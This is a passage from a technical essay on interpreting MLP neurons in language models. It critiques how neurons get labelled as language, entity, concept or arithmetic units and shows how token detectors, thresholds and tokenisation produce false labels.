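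The labels are also inconsistent between papers. A companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), calls neuron 2 "general punctuation" and neuron 2460 "content words", and notes the lack of independent validation. *Darkness Visible*, however, describes neuron 2 as silent at clause boundaries, where punctuation is common.

Whether a neuron is "always-on" depends on the firing threshold. *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing if its absolute value exceeds 0.1, which includes some negative outputs. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* counts only values above +0.1, and neuron 2's firing frequency is 78.3% instead of 88.4%. The average firing frequency for the seven neurons falls from 74.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 23.4% at 1.0.

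The evidence for the seven neurons as a group is stronger. Balogh describes them as 93 to 98% mutually exclusive with neuron 2123, which fires on 11.3% of tokens. This score is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, out of all tokens on which at least one fires. Firing rates partly explain the high scores, since two independent neurons that fire on 78.3% and 11.3% of tokens would score 89%. Neurons 2 and 2123 score 95.7%.

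Of 1,000 random sets of seven frequently firing neurons and one rarer one, 220 had higher average exclusivity than the real set. But none matched the real set's contrast in firing rates, where neuron 2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens when the other seven are all silent and on only 0.5% when all seven fire. Balogh's results are good evidence that the seven neurons jointly predict when neuron 2123 fires, but they do not support the neurons' separate linguistic labels.

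### Scores built on activation probability

Some studies use activation frequency directly as the measure of selectivity. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find neurons specific to French, Chinese and other languages. For each language k, they measure p_k, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation (the gate, in gated models) is positive. They divide each p_k by the sum over all languages to get p′_k, and calculate

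LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k ln p′_k.

The score is low when a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. With seven languages, it ranges from 0 to ln 7, or about 1.95. Four invented neurons show how the score treats different firing frequencies.

| Frequency in French | Frequency in each of six other languages | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 1.23 |
| 0.06% | 0.005% | 1.23 |
| 0.001% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.95 |

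Dividing by the sum discards how often a neuron fires overall, so the neurons with French frequencies of 60% and 0.06% get the same score. In a sample of 100,000 tokens per language, a frequency of 0.001% is a single firing, but it gets the best possible score.

Tang and colleagues exclude neurons that rarely fire in any language by requiring a minimum activation probability in at least one. The minimum is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 51.5% in LLaMA-2-70B. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold, explaining that inactive neurons would otherwise trivially get low entropy. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a threshold of 55.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

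Requiring a neuron to fire on more than 50% of French tokens excludes rarely firing neurons that look selective by chance, but it also excludes any neuron that responds to a feature found in only a tenth of French tokens. A percentile threshold also depends on how many neurons are dead. If 70% were dead, the top 5% of all neurons would be the top 17% or so of living ones.

Tang and colleagues select the passing neurons whose LAPE is in the lowest 1%. Setting one language's neurons to zero mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language. In LLaMA-2-70B they found only 836 English neurons, compared with 4,980 to 6,154 for each of six other languages. They speculate that English needs fewer specific neurons because it is the model's dominant language.

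### Comparing whole distributions

A neuron can fire on every token and still have values that differ in size between languages. Suppose its values average 5 on French and 3 on six other languages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The neuron is positive on practically every token, so its LAPE is at the maximum, even though its French values hardly overlap with the others.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces firing rates with an overlap coefficient for each pair of languages,

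S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

where p_k(v) is now the probability density of activation value v in language k. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. For French and any other language in the example, it is about 0.05.

The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It selects the neurons with the lowest overlap, which are the bottom 1% in the main experiments. The smaller group becomes the neuron's set of languages.

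The results suggest another reason why LAPE finds few English neurons. It counts positive values, so it cannot detect neurons whose average on English text is negative. In three models, these made up between 63% and 72% of the neurons that the new method assigned to English alone.

Replacing the selected neurons' values with averages from the other languages tests whether those neurons matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this to the 61 English neurons found with LAPE raised the prediction loss on English by 0.004, while doing it to the new method's 188 neurons raised it by 1.47. Setting those 188 neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011, probably because many of their values on English text were already close to zero.

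The replacement moves each selected neuron far from its usual value, which could raise the loss by itself, so the researchers also shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on average over all seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

Many of the neurons that the method associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B should be labeled as neurons for Chinese and Japanese. The method assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and replacing their values had almost no effect. Of all the neurons it associated with Chinese, 93.3% were shared with at least one other language, and 57.6% (232 neurons) belonged to a group for Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the values of this group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

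Tang and colleagues had already found that about 25% of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese overlapped. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages if the entropy is low enough. "Chinese neuron" is therefore too narrow a label for most of the Chinese-associated neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers link the shared group to the characters that Chinese and Japanese have in common, so some of these neurons may respond to particular characters rather than to a language. The comparison also included only seven languages, so a neuron that seems specific to Spanish might be shared if Portuguese were added.

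### How many firings are enough

Before ranking neurons, the researcher can require a minimum number of firings. If each firing is equally likely to fall in either set, a neuron that fires k times has a 1/2^k chance of firing only on sums. To keep the chance of even one false perfect score among 352,256 neurons below 5%, she would need at least 23 firings per neuron. She should count the prompts in which a neuron fires, because several firings in one prompt may have the same cause.

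A few firings are weak evidence that a neuron is selective. If a neuron fires three times, all on sums, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of its firings that are on sums is 29% to 100%. The lower limit rises to 69% if all of 10 firings are on sums, and to 85% if all of 23 are.

A minimum number of firings should not permanently exclude rare neurons. The Obama neuron described by Yona and colleagues probably fires rarely on general text, but prompts about Obama can make it fire often enough for a test. For an unexplained rare neuron, researchers can search a large body of text for more firings, propose a label, and test it on new prompts.

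For always-on neurons, a researcher should report both firing rates and the difference between them. In the example with rates of 90% and 88%, the 95% interval for the difference is 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points if tokens are independent. Balogh calculates intervals by resampling whole sequences of 1,024 tokens, which accounts for the similarity between tokens in the same text.

A neuron's firing rate under a condition should be compared with its rate on tokens outside that condition, not on all tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, neuron 611 fires on 67.2% of all tokens and on 71.8% of tokens where neuron 2123 fires. The ratio is only 1.07, although the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Neuron 2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens at the threshold used here, so those tokens dominate neuron 611's overall rate. On the remaining tokens, neuron 611 must fire about 56% of the time. The difference of about 16 percentage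 points is much larger than the ratio suggests.

Finally, she should repeat the analysis at several thresholds. A neuron whose activation is always 0.12 on sums and 0.08 on capitals has a perfect index at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.05 it fires on everything and its index is 0, and at 0.2 it never fires. Shuffling the prompt labels or running the same search on an untrained model would show how many high scores the procedure produces without real selectivity.

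## Token and phrase detectors taken for concept neurons

A neuron that fires on every target prompt and on no control prompt can be a token detector, which responds only to a word that the target prompts share. A phrase detector, or n-gram detector, responds only to a short sequence of tokens. For example, a "high school" neuron fires on "school" only if the previous token is "high". If all the prompts about education contain "high school", a researcher can mistake this neuron for an education neuron.

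### How to identify a token detector

Voita and colleagues searched the OPT models for token detectors in three steps.

1. Select neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron activates at least 95% of the time.
3. Accept the neuron if the tokens kept in step 2 still account for at least 95% of its activations.

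These counts are for an invented neuron.

| Token | Occurrences | Activations | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| "schools" | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| "college" | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All others | 5 million | 9 | Almost 0% |

Step 2 keeps "school" and "schools", which account for 1,281 of the 1,330 activations (96%), so the neuron is a token detector. If it fired on half the occurrences of "college", their share would fall to 86% and the neuron would fail the rule, although it would still respond to only three words. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

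The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to several forms of one word. For example, neuron 23921 in layer 10 detects "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Each layer's detectors cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000. A researcher who uses the same common word in all her prompts therefore has a fair chance of finding a neuron that detects that word.

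Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 models and called them unigram neurons. They were the most common type among neurons that recurred across models, and most were in the first two layers. Many had near duplicates in the same model that responded to the same word. A localizer could return several of these duplicates, and their similar responses would not be independent evidence for a concept.

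Some neurons respond to the previous token rather than the current one. For example, one fires after almost any token that contains a comma. The three-step rule would miss this neuron because it uses only the current token.

A neuron's output can also show that it is a token detector. For over 80% of the detectors that Voita and colleagues found, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, so firing lowers the scores of those tokens. Neuron 23921 lowers the scores of "school" and "schools", and raises those of "girl", "boy" and "district", which are plausible continuations, as in "schoolgirl" and "school district". The neuron appears to help the model move from the current word to the next one, which requires no general representation of education.

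### How a "school" detector passes for an education neuron

Suppose the researcher looks for education neurons with 100 prompts about education and 100 about the weather. She records each neuron's maximum activation on each prompt. One neuron detects the word "school", with an activation of 5 wherever the word occurs and 0 everywhere else. None of the weather prompts contain the word.

| Education prompts with "school" | AUROC | Selectivity index |
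|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.60 | 1 |

The index is perfect even when the neuron is silent on four in five education prompts. AUROC drops, but the detector could still rank high with a score of 0.80.

Many researchers check a neuron's label by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly. These texts don't reliably distinguish a detector for the word "school" from a neuron that responds to education, because most texts that contain "school" are about education. If 2% of the word's occurrences refer to a school of fish, a random sample of 20 occurrences has a 67% chance of including none of them. All 20 texts would then fit the label "education". The list also leaves out every text about pupils, teachers or exams on which the neuron did not activate.

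### Word form and word meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the effect of a shared word with that of a shared meaning. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. They paired the sentences in four ways, shown here for "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
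| Same word | "bank" (money) with "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) with "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) with a synonym | "bank" (money) with an unrelated word |

They recorded all MLP neurons at the last token of the word in each sentence, and measured the similarity of each pair as the cosine between the two lists of activations. If neurons mainly represented meaning, "bank" would be more similar to its synonym than to "bank" in its other sense. The opposite was true on average at every layer of nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

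Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the effect as

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

where each S is the average similarity when the sentences share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. R is positive when a shared word produces more similarity than a shared meaning. They also calculated R from the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has processed them.

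| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

They conclude that the effect does not come only from the embeddings, because R is higher in the first layer of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA than in the embeddings. But the increase is only 0.02 to 0.10, and R is much lower in later layers. The simplest reading is that word identity enters with the input and the model gradually adds meaning.

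Some of the overlap is unavoidable in models that process text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", GPT-2 processes "bank" before "river", so it can't use "river" to determine the sense of "bank" at that point. BERT and ELECTRA use the words on both sides, and R falls more steeply with depth in these models. But it never reaches zero, so missing context can't explain all of the overlap.

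Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that distinguish the senses of a word. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its mean activations on the two senses by its standard deviation, and called the neuron sense-selective if the result exceeded 2. In every layer of GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of neurons passed. The highest share they report is 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

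A threshold of 2 is strict. For normally distributed activations it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, so a neuron with an AUROC of 0.90 would fail. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubled the number of sense-selective neurons, but they remained below 2%. Small samples, however, let more neurons pass by chance. Some words had only five sentences per sense, and at that size about 1.3% of neurons with normally distributed activations would pass. With ten per sense, close to the study's average, only about 0.03% would.

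An ablation experiment gives some evidence that the selected neurons matter. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their average values. When they did this to neurons selective for the second sense, perplexity rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. The result for the first sense was weaker. Perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences with that sense, while ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64.

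They also selected the neurons that responded most consistently and specifically to each word, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons hardly distinguished the word's two senses, and only 0.1% were sense-selective. A neuron that responds reliably to "bank" is therefore a poor candidate for the label "finance", even if most sentences in the original search were about money.

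### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Researchers increasingly use language models to describe neurons. Arora and colleagues used an existing set of such descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B. To make this set, one language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate. The candidate that gave the best predictions became the description. Each neuron has one description for positive activations and another for negative activations.

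For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", Arora and colleagues list the neurons that most affect the choice between "have" and "has". They give 28 descriptions for the 14 neurons listed at the subject noun. About half name particular words or word endings, such as "exist", "there", "Times" and "none of". The selection method may favour such descriptions, because a second model can easily predict activations from the presence of a word.

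The researchers also interpreted some of these neurons by hand.

| Neuron and sign | Automatic description | Interpretation by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, neuron 12056, positive | The token "podem" (Portuguese for "they can") | Plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese |
| Layer 19, neuron 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
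| Layer 17, neuron 4140, positive | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |

The description "podem" is too narrow, while "objects or concepts" is too broad and leaves out the grammar. So an automatic description that names a token is not enough to classify a neuron as a token detector. The manual interpretations are also inconclusive, because they rely on the strongest activations. The evidence for neuron 4140 is better than for most, because its examples include English "EVs" and a plural Russian word for "deep blue", which share no token.

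A description that names a common word can also belong to a neuron with a more specific role. The description of neuron 8079 in layer 23 for negative activations refers to "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron affects these answers, but to support the whole description, a researcher would also need to check that it stays inactive on "is" in other sentences.

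### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for neurons that represent particular people and places. They call these neurons entity cells. To find them, they took each neuron's standardised activation at the end of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and ranked the neurons by a stability score,

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

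where z is the standardised activation and both statistics are taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron scores high if its activation is far from its usual value and changes little between prompts. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidate neurons for 200 entities were in layers 0 to 5. For 131 of these neurons, suppression mainly harmed recall about the neuron's own entity. Yona and colleagues then tested whether activating each of the 131 could restore facts about its entity when the name was missing.

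They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the layer's values at "X" to their average over many entities. They then activated the cell of the missing entity. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The test included only the 109 questions the model had answered correctly with the name present.

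| Intervention at "X" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average values only | 1.8% |
| Average values and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average values and the correct cell | 63.3% |

The difference is 69 correct answers against two. Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength for each entity separately from nine values, which they acknowledge could inflate the result. But nine attempts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if each had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time.

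The experiment is good evidence that the cell's output helps the model retrieve facts about the entity, but it does not show what activates the cell in ordinary text. A detector for the token "Obama" could produce the same result, because a model could use the name's last token to start retrieving facts about him. Suppression has the same limitation. Whether the cells are token detectors or entity neurons must therefore be judged from how Yona and colleagues selected them and how they respond to other forms of the name.

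### What the stability score rewards

The stability score may favour early layers. The last token of the name is the same in every prompt, and early layers have added little information from the changing words around it. A neuron that responds mainly to that token will have nearly constant activations. In later layers, "origin" and "location" can affect the activations more, which raises the standard deviation.

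Yona and colleagues used two prompts per entity, so a small difference between two values can greatly change the score. These two neurons are invented.

| Neuron | z on prompt 1 | z on prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5.00 | 5.02 | 5.01 | 0.01 | 2,510 |
| Later layer | 20 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 125 |

The later neuron responds five times more strongly, but its score is only a twentieth as high. It could respond only to the entity and still score lower than a token detector. However, the score doesn't necessarily limit candidates to the first few layers. Using the same method, Yona and colleagues found candidates spread across more layers, including deeper ones, in models outside the Qwen family, so some of the concentration in Qwen2.5-7B probably reflects the model itself.

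The baseline raises a separate doubt, because the mean and standard deviation used to calculate z came from the last tokens of the generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". These prompts tend to end in words like "in", while the entity activations come from the ends of names. Suppose a neuron is almost silent on "in", with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, but activates at 1 at the end of any name. Its z would be 50 for Obama and for every other name. It would be about 0 if the baseline were other names.

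Nearly every entity in the published list has its own top-ranked neuron. If this error dominated the search, the same few name neurons would rank first for most entities. The baseline could still inflate the scores of neurons that rarely fire on the generic prompts, so measuring the baseline at the ends of other names would be a fairer test.

### Names or entities?

Some of the listed cells appear to respond to the last word of the name. Three pairs of entities share a cell in Qwen2.5-7B.

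| Entities | Shared cell |
|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Layer 2, neuron 17460 |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, neuron 10473 |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Layer 1, neuron 7726 |

Japan and the Empire of Japan are closely related, but Helen is not a city, and Atlético de Madrid is a football club. The Madrid cell passed the suppression check for both the city and the club. That check compares an entity with other entities, and comparing Madrid with an unrelated entity such as Donald Trump would not reveal that a neuron responds to every name ending in "Madrid".

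Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different cells, in layers 1 and 4, so the New Mexico cell probably responds to more than the last token. It could represent the state, or it could detect the phrase "New Mexico".

The 200 entities also include films whose titles are ordinary words, such as *Cars*, *Up*, *Seven* and *Frozen*. In a prompt like "The origin of Cars", little apart from the capital letter suggests a film. The cells for all four titles passed the suppression check, but they may also respond to the ordinary words. Testing them on sentences such as "Two cars stood outside" would help show whether they do.

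The best evidence against simple token detection is that the different forms of a name described earlier usually led to the same cell. A token detector could easily match misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" that keep the token "Obama". It would be much harder for one to match "FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which end in different tokens, or "Paris" across different scripts, so these cells must respond to more than one spelling.

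A neuron that detects several forms of a name could still pass all of these tests. To check whether the Obama neuron represents the person, a researcher could use a description that omits his name, such as "the 44th president of the United States". If the neuron also responded to the description, the evidence that it represents Obama himself would be much stronger. If it didn't, "neuron for Obama's name" would be a more accurate label, even though the neuron affects what the model can recall about him.

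Results from models other than Qwen2.5 also limit the general claim. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the suppression check, how many of the passing candidates restored facts about their entity, and how often different forms of a name led to exactly the same cell.

| Model | Passed suppression | Restored facts | Same cell for other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 | 30% |
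| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 cells that passed the suppression check also restored facts by this measure. OLMo-7B had a similar success rate but far fewer eligible cells, and suppressing one of its cells also harmed recall about the comparison entity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but this is not an independent replication, as with the chat versions of LLaMA2. The evidence for entity cells is strongest in one model, and in that model it is strongest for the few entities whose names Yona and colleagues varied most.

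### Checks for token and phrase detectors

No single change of wording separates all the possibilities. The table shows what three idealised neurons would do on new prompts.

| Prompt | "School" detector | "High school" detector | Education neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| She teaches at a high school | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The boat followed a large school of fish | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The pupils revised for their exams | Silent | Silent | Fires |
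| Ella enseña en una escuela | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Words with two senses distinguish the "school" detector from the education neuron, but not the "high school" detector. Synonyms and related words distinguish both detectors from the education neuron. For models that read from left to right, the test sentence should put the context before the ambiguous word, as in "The fishermen saw a school".

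A translation is the most useful test when it shares no tokens with the original. Words in another script usually share none, but French "éducation" may share a token with English "education". If the neuron fails to activate on a translation, that does not prove it is a token detector, because the model may represent education separately in each language.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which prompts contain the right word in the wrong role. It notes that studies with template prompts rarely include such examples, and it makes them a fixed control set. A suitable control for a neuron thought to detect "for" loops might be the word "for" in a code comment. A researcher looking for arithmetic neurons needs similar controls for digits and operators.

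A researcher can also hold out whole words, not just prompts. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 education prompts contained "school", and the detector's AUROC was 0.80. On the 40 prompts without the word, its AUROC would be 0.50. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend a similar check for lists of top-activating examples. They suggest seeing whether the examples share a word and, if they do, testing whether the neuron's response depends on the word's sense.

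To measure how much a word explains across ordinary text, a researcher can use the reduction in variance that Gurnee and colleagues calculate for their neuron labels,

1 − [(1 − β)σ²₀ + βσ²₁] / σ²

where β is the share of tokens to which the label applies, σ²₁ and σ²₀ are the variances of the activation on tokens with and without the label, and σ² is its variance on all tokens. Suppose "school" makes up 1% of tokens, and education words, including "school", make up 5%. Two neurons have an average activation of 5 on the tokens they respond to, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average of 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

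| Neuron responds to | Variance explained by "school" | Variance explained by all education words |
|---|---|---|
| "School" only | 95% | 18% |
| All education words | 19% | 98% |

The comparison identifies which label fits better, but a neuron that responds to a fixed list of education words would also score 98%. To test for this, the researcher can compute the neuron's average activation for each token in one text sample, then predict its activations in another sample from the current token alone. If these predictions are nearly perfect, the neuron ignores context, and even a broad label should describe a set of words. She needs a separate sample because a token that occurs only once would otherwise predict its own activation perfectly.

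Repeating the calculation with the previous token, and then with pairs of tokens, can reveal previous-token neurons and phrase detectors. Even an irrelevant token will predict the activation slightly, because words in the same text share a topic. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimates this baseline effect from tokens roughly 24 to 60 positions earlier. If "school" explains 12% of a neuron's response at the current position and 10% at those distant positions, the neuron responds mostly to the surrounding text, so it is not a "school" detector either.

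## Number tokenisation and supposed arithmetic neurons

A search for arithmetic neurons is especially likely to return token detectors, because sums contain digits and symbols that ordinary sentences lack. The same number can also be one token or several, depending on the model's tokenizer, so a unit may respond to how a number is split rather than to its value.

### How tokenizers split numbers

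Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. A familiar year may be a single token, while a rarer four-digit number takes two. Nikankin and colleagues give 520 as the limit for single-token numbers in GPT-J and Pythia.

The first LLaMA models and Gemma 2 give every digit its own token. Llama 3.1 splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, so every number from 0 to 999 is one token. The first row of the table shows only one possible result, because learned pieces differ between tokenizers.

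| Method | 417 | 1234 | 12345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pieces | 417 | 12, 34 | 12, 345 |
| Single digits | 4, 1, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Up to three digits from the left | 417 | 123, 4 | 123, 45 |

In Llama 3.1, a number's units digit is the third digit of its token in 417, a token by itself in 1234, the second digit of a two-digit token in 12345, and the third digit of its token again in 123456. A neuron that detects the token "4" would therefore respond to 1234 but not to 34, although both end in 4.

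The token "123" can be the whole number 123 or the start of a longer number, such as 1234 or 12345. The model reads from left to right, so a neuron's activation at "123" cannot depend on the digits that follow.

Grouping from the left also misaligns numbers of different lengths. In 1234 + 567, the model has to add the separate token "4" to the 7 inside "567". Grouping from the right would split 1234 into "1" and "234", and "234" lines up with "567". Singh and Strouse tested this in *Tokenization Counts* (2024) on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also used tokens of up to three digits. They inserted commas to force grouping from the right, and accuracy on addition rose substantially. The gap between the two directions was smaller in larger models.

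*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on three-digit addition in newer models. Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, got 98.5% right, while Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which use multi-digit tokens, got 100% and 99%. But these sums involved no carrying and no numbers long enough for Llama's tokeniser to split, so the results are weak evidence about the misalignment that Singh and Strouse studied.

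### False labels from number tokens

The simplest neuron that could be mistaken for an addition neuron detects "+". With maximum pooling, it separates sums from prompts about capitals with an AUROC of 1.

A neuron that really helps to add may score much lower. For example, suppose a neuron has the value 6 when the answer ends in 3 or 4, and 0 on all other sums and on the capitals. If answers end in each digit equally often, its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a localizer would rank it far below the "+" detector.

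Number tokenisation can also make a neuron falsely appear to detect magnitude. Nikankin and colleagues passed the numbers from 0 to 300 through the first MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that neuron 7101 activates for numbers greater than 100. Within the tested range, these are almost exactly the numbers with three-digit tokens, so the neuron could equally be detecting three-digit tokens. The string "045" would help separate these explanations, because Llama 3 has tokens with leading zeros. A three-digit-token detector should activate on it, but a magnitude neuron should not.

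Neuron 6206 in the same MLP activates for numbers near 170 or near 17. These numbers differ tenfold but share their leading digits, so "numbers near 170" would be a poor label for the neuron.

Comparing hard sums with easy ones, as Jamaa and colleagues did, can produce a third false label. Hard sums often have longer numbers, which take more tokens. A hypothetical neuron that activates with a value of 5 on the second token of any split number would therefore appear to respond to difficulty. The token counts here exclude spaces, which some tokenizers turn into separate tokens.

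| Prompt | Requires carrying | Tokens in Llama 3.1 | Neuron's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = | No | 4 | 0 |
| 4827 + 3956 = | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| 1000 + 2000 = | No | 6 | 5 |
| 278 + 596 = | Yes | 4 | 0 |

The first two rows alone suggest that the neuron responds to difficulty. The last two rows reverse the relationship between difficulty and length, and the neuron's activation follows length.

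### Crossing operator, operands and written form

The researcher can separately vary the operator, the operands (the numbers it applies to) and the written form of a calculation, instead of comparing sums with capitals. Two operators, two pairs of operands and two forms give eight prompts. The table shows the maximum activation of four invented neurons on each of these prompts and on a ninth, control prompt.

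| Prompt | Answer | "+" detector | "47" detector | Neuron for answers from 80 to 99 | Addition neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 36 = | 83 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 82 + 15 = | 97 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 47 − 36 = | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 82 − 15 = | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| forty-seven plus thirty-six equals | 83 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| eighty-two plus fifteen equals | 97 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| forty-seven minus thirty-six equals | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
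| eighty-two minus fifteen equals | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 119 − 36 = | 83 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

For each form, the researcher subtracts a neuron's average activation on subtractions from its average on additions. The difference for the "+" detector is 6 in symbols and 0 in words. Averaging over both forms would give 3 and make the detector look like a weak addition neuron, so she needs to report the two differences separately. For the "47" detector, the difference is 0 in both forms.

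The neuron for answers from 80 to 99 has a difference of 6 in both forms, like the addition neuron. The eight prompts can't separate the two neurons because adding two positive numbers always gives a larger answer than subtracting one from the other. Only the ninth prompt, a subtraction with the answer 83, distinguishes them.

A neuron that detects both "+" and "plus" would still pass all nine tests. To rule this out, the researcher needs additions that contain neither, such as "The sum of 47 and 36 is" or a question asking which month comes six months after August.

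### Numerals, number words and facts

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, compared GPT-J's answers to the same kinds of question with numerals and with number words. They ran the model on one question and replaced a single unit's value with its value on another question that had different operands. The unit's indirect effect is

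IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

where r′ is the answer to the question the model is reading, r is the answer to the other question, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. If P(r) rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and P(r′) falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the effect is ½(0.20 + 0.25) = 0.225.

A neuron that only detects "+" would score zero, because both questions have the same operator and the neuron's activation would not change. The method therefore rules out the simplest kind of false addition neuron, but it can't show that a unit is specific to addition.

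Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP output in layer 19. They call these dimensions neurons, but the dimensions have the same axes as the residual stream and are not MLP neurons in the sense used here. They compared the top 400 dimensions for each of four tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in number words, finding a number stated in the prompt, and recalling facts. All the numbers were between 1 and 20.

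| Comparison | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22 to 23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9 to 10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

The 50% overlap means that about 200 units were on both arithmetic lists, compared with 39 expected by chance. Detectors for particular digit tokens can't explain this, because the second list came from questions with number words. Outlier dimensions that affect every prediction can't explain it either, because they would also raise the overlap with facts above chance.

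The overlap with number retrieval is about twice what chance would produce, so some of the units probably help the model represent or output numbers whether or not it has to calculate. The other half of each arithmetic list did not appear in the list for the other written form. Stolfo and colleagues note that comparing rankings also ignores how large each unit's effect is.

The pattern was similar for whole MLPs. At the last token, MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total effect (on a logarithmic scale) across all MLPs for arithmetic with numerals and 27.8% with number words, compared with 8.7% for number retrieval and 4.2% for facts. When the two arithmetic questions had different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the share for numerals fell to 4.4%. The effect of these MLPs therefore depends mainly on the result, not the operands. LLaMA 7B,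 which splits numbers into single-digit tokens, had a similar drop, from 36.1% to 7.5%, although Stolfo and colleagues had to restrict its answers to one digit.

### A bag of heuristics

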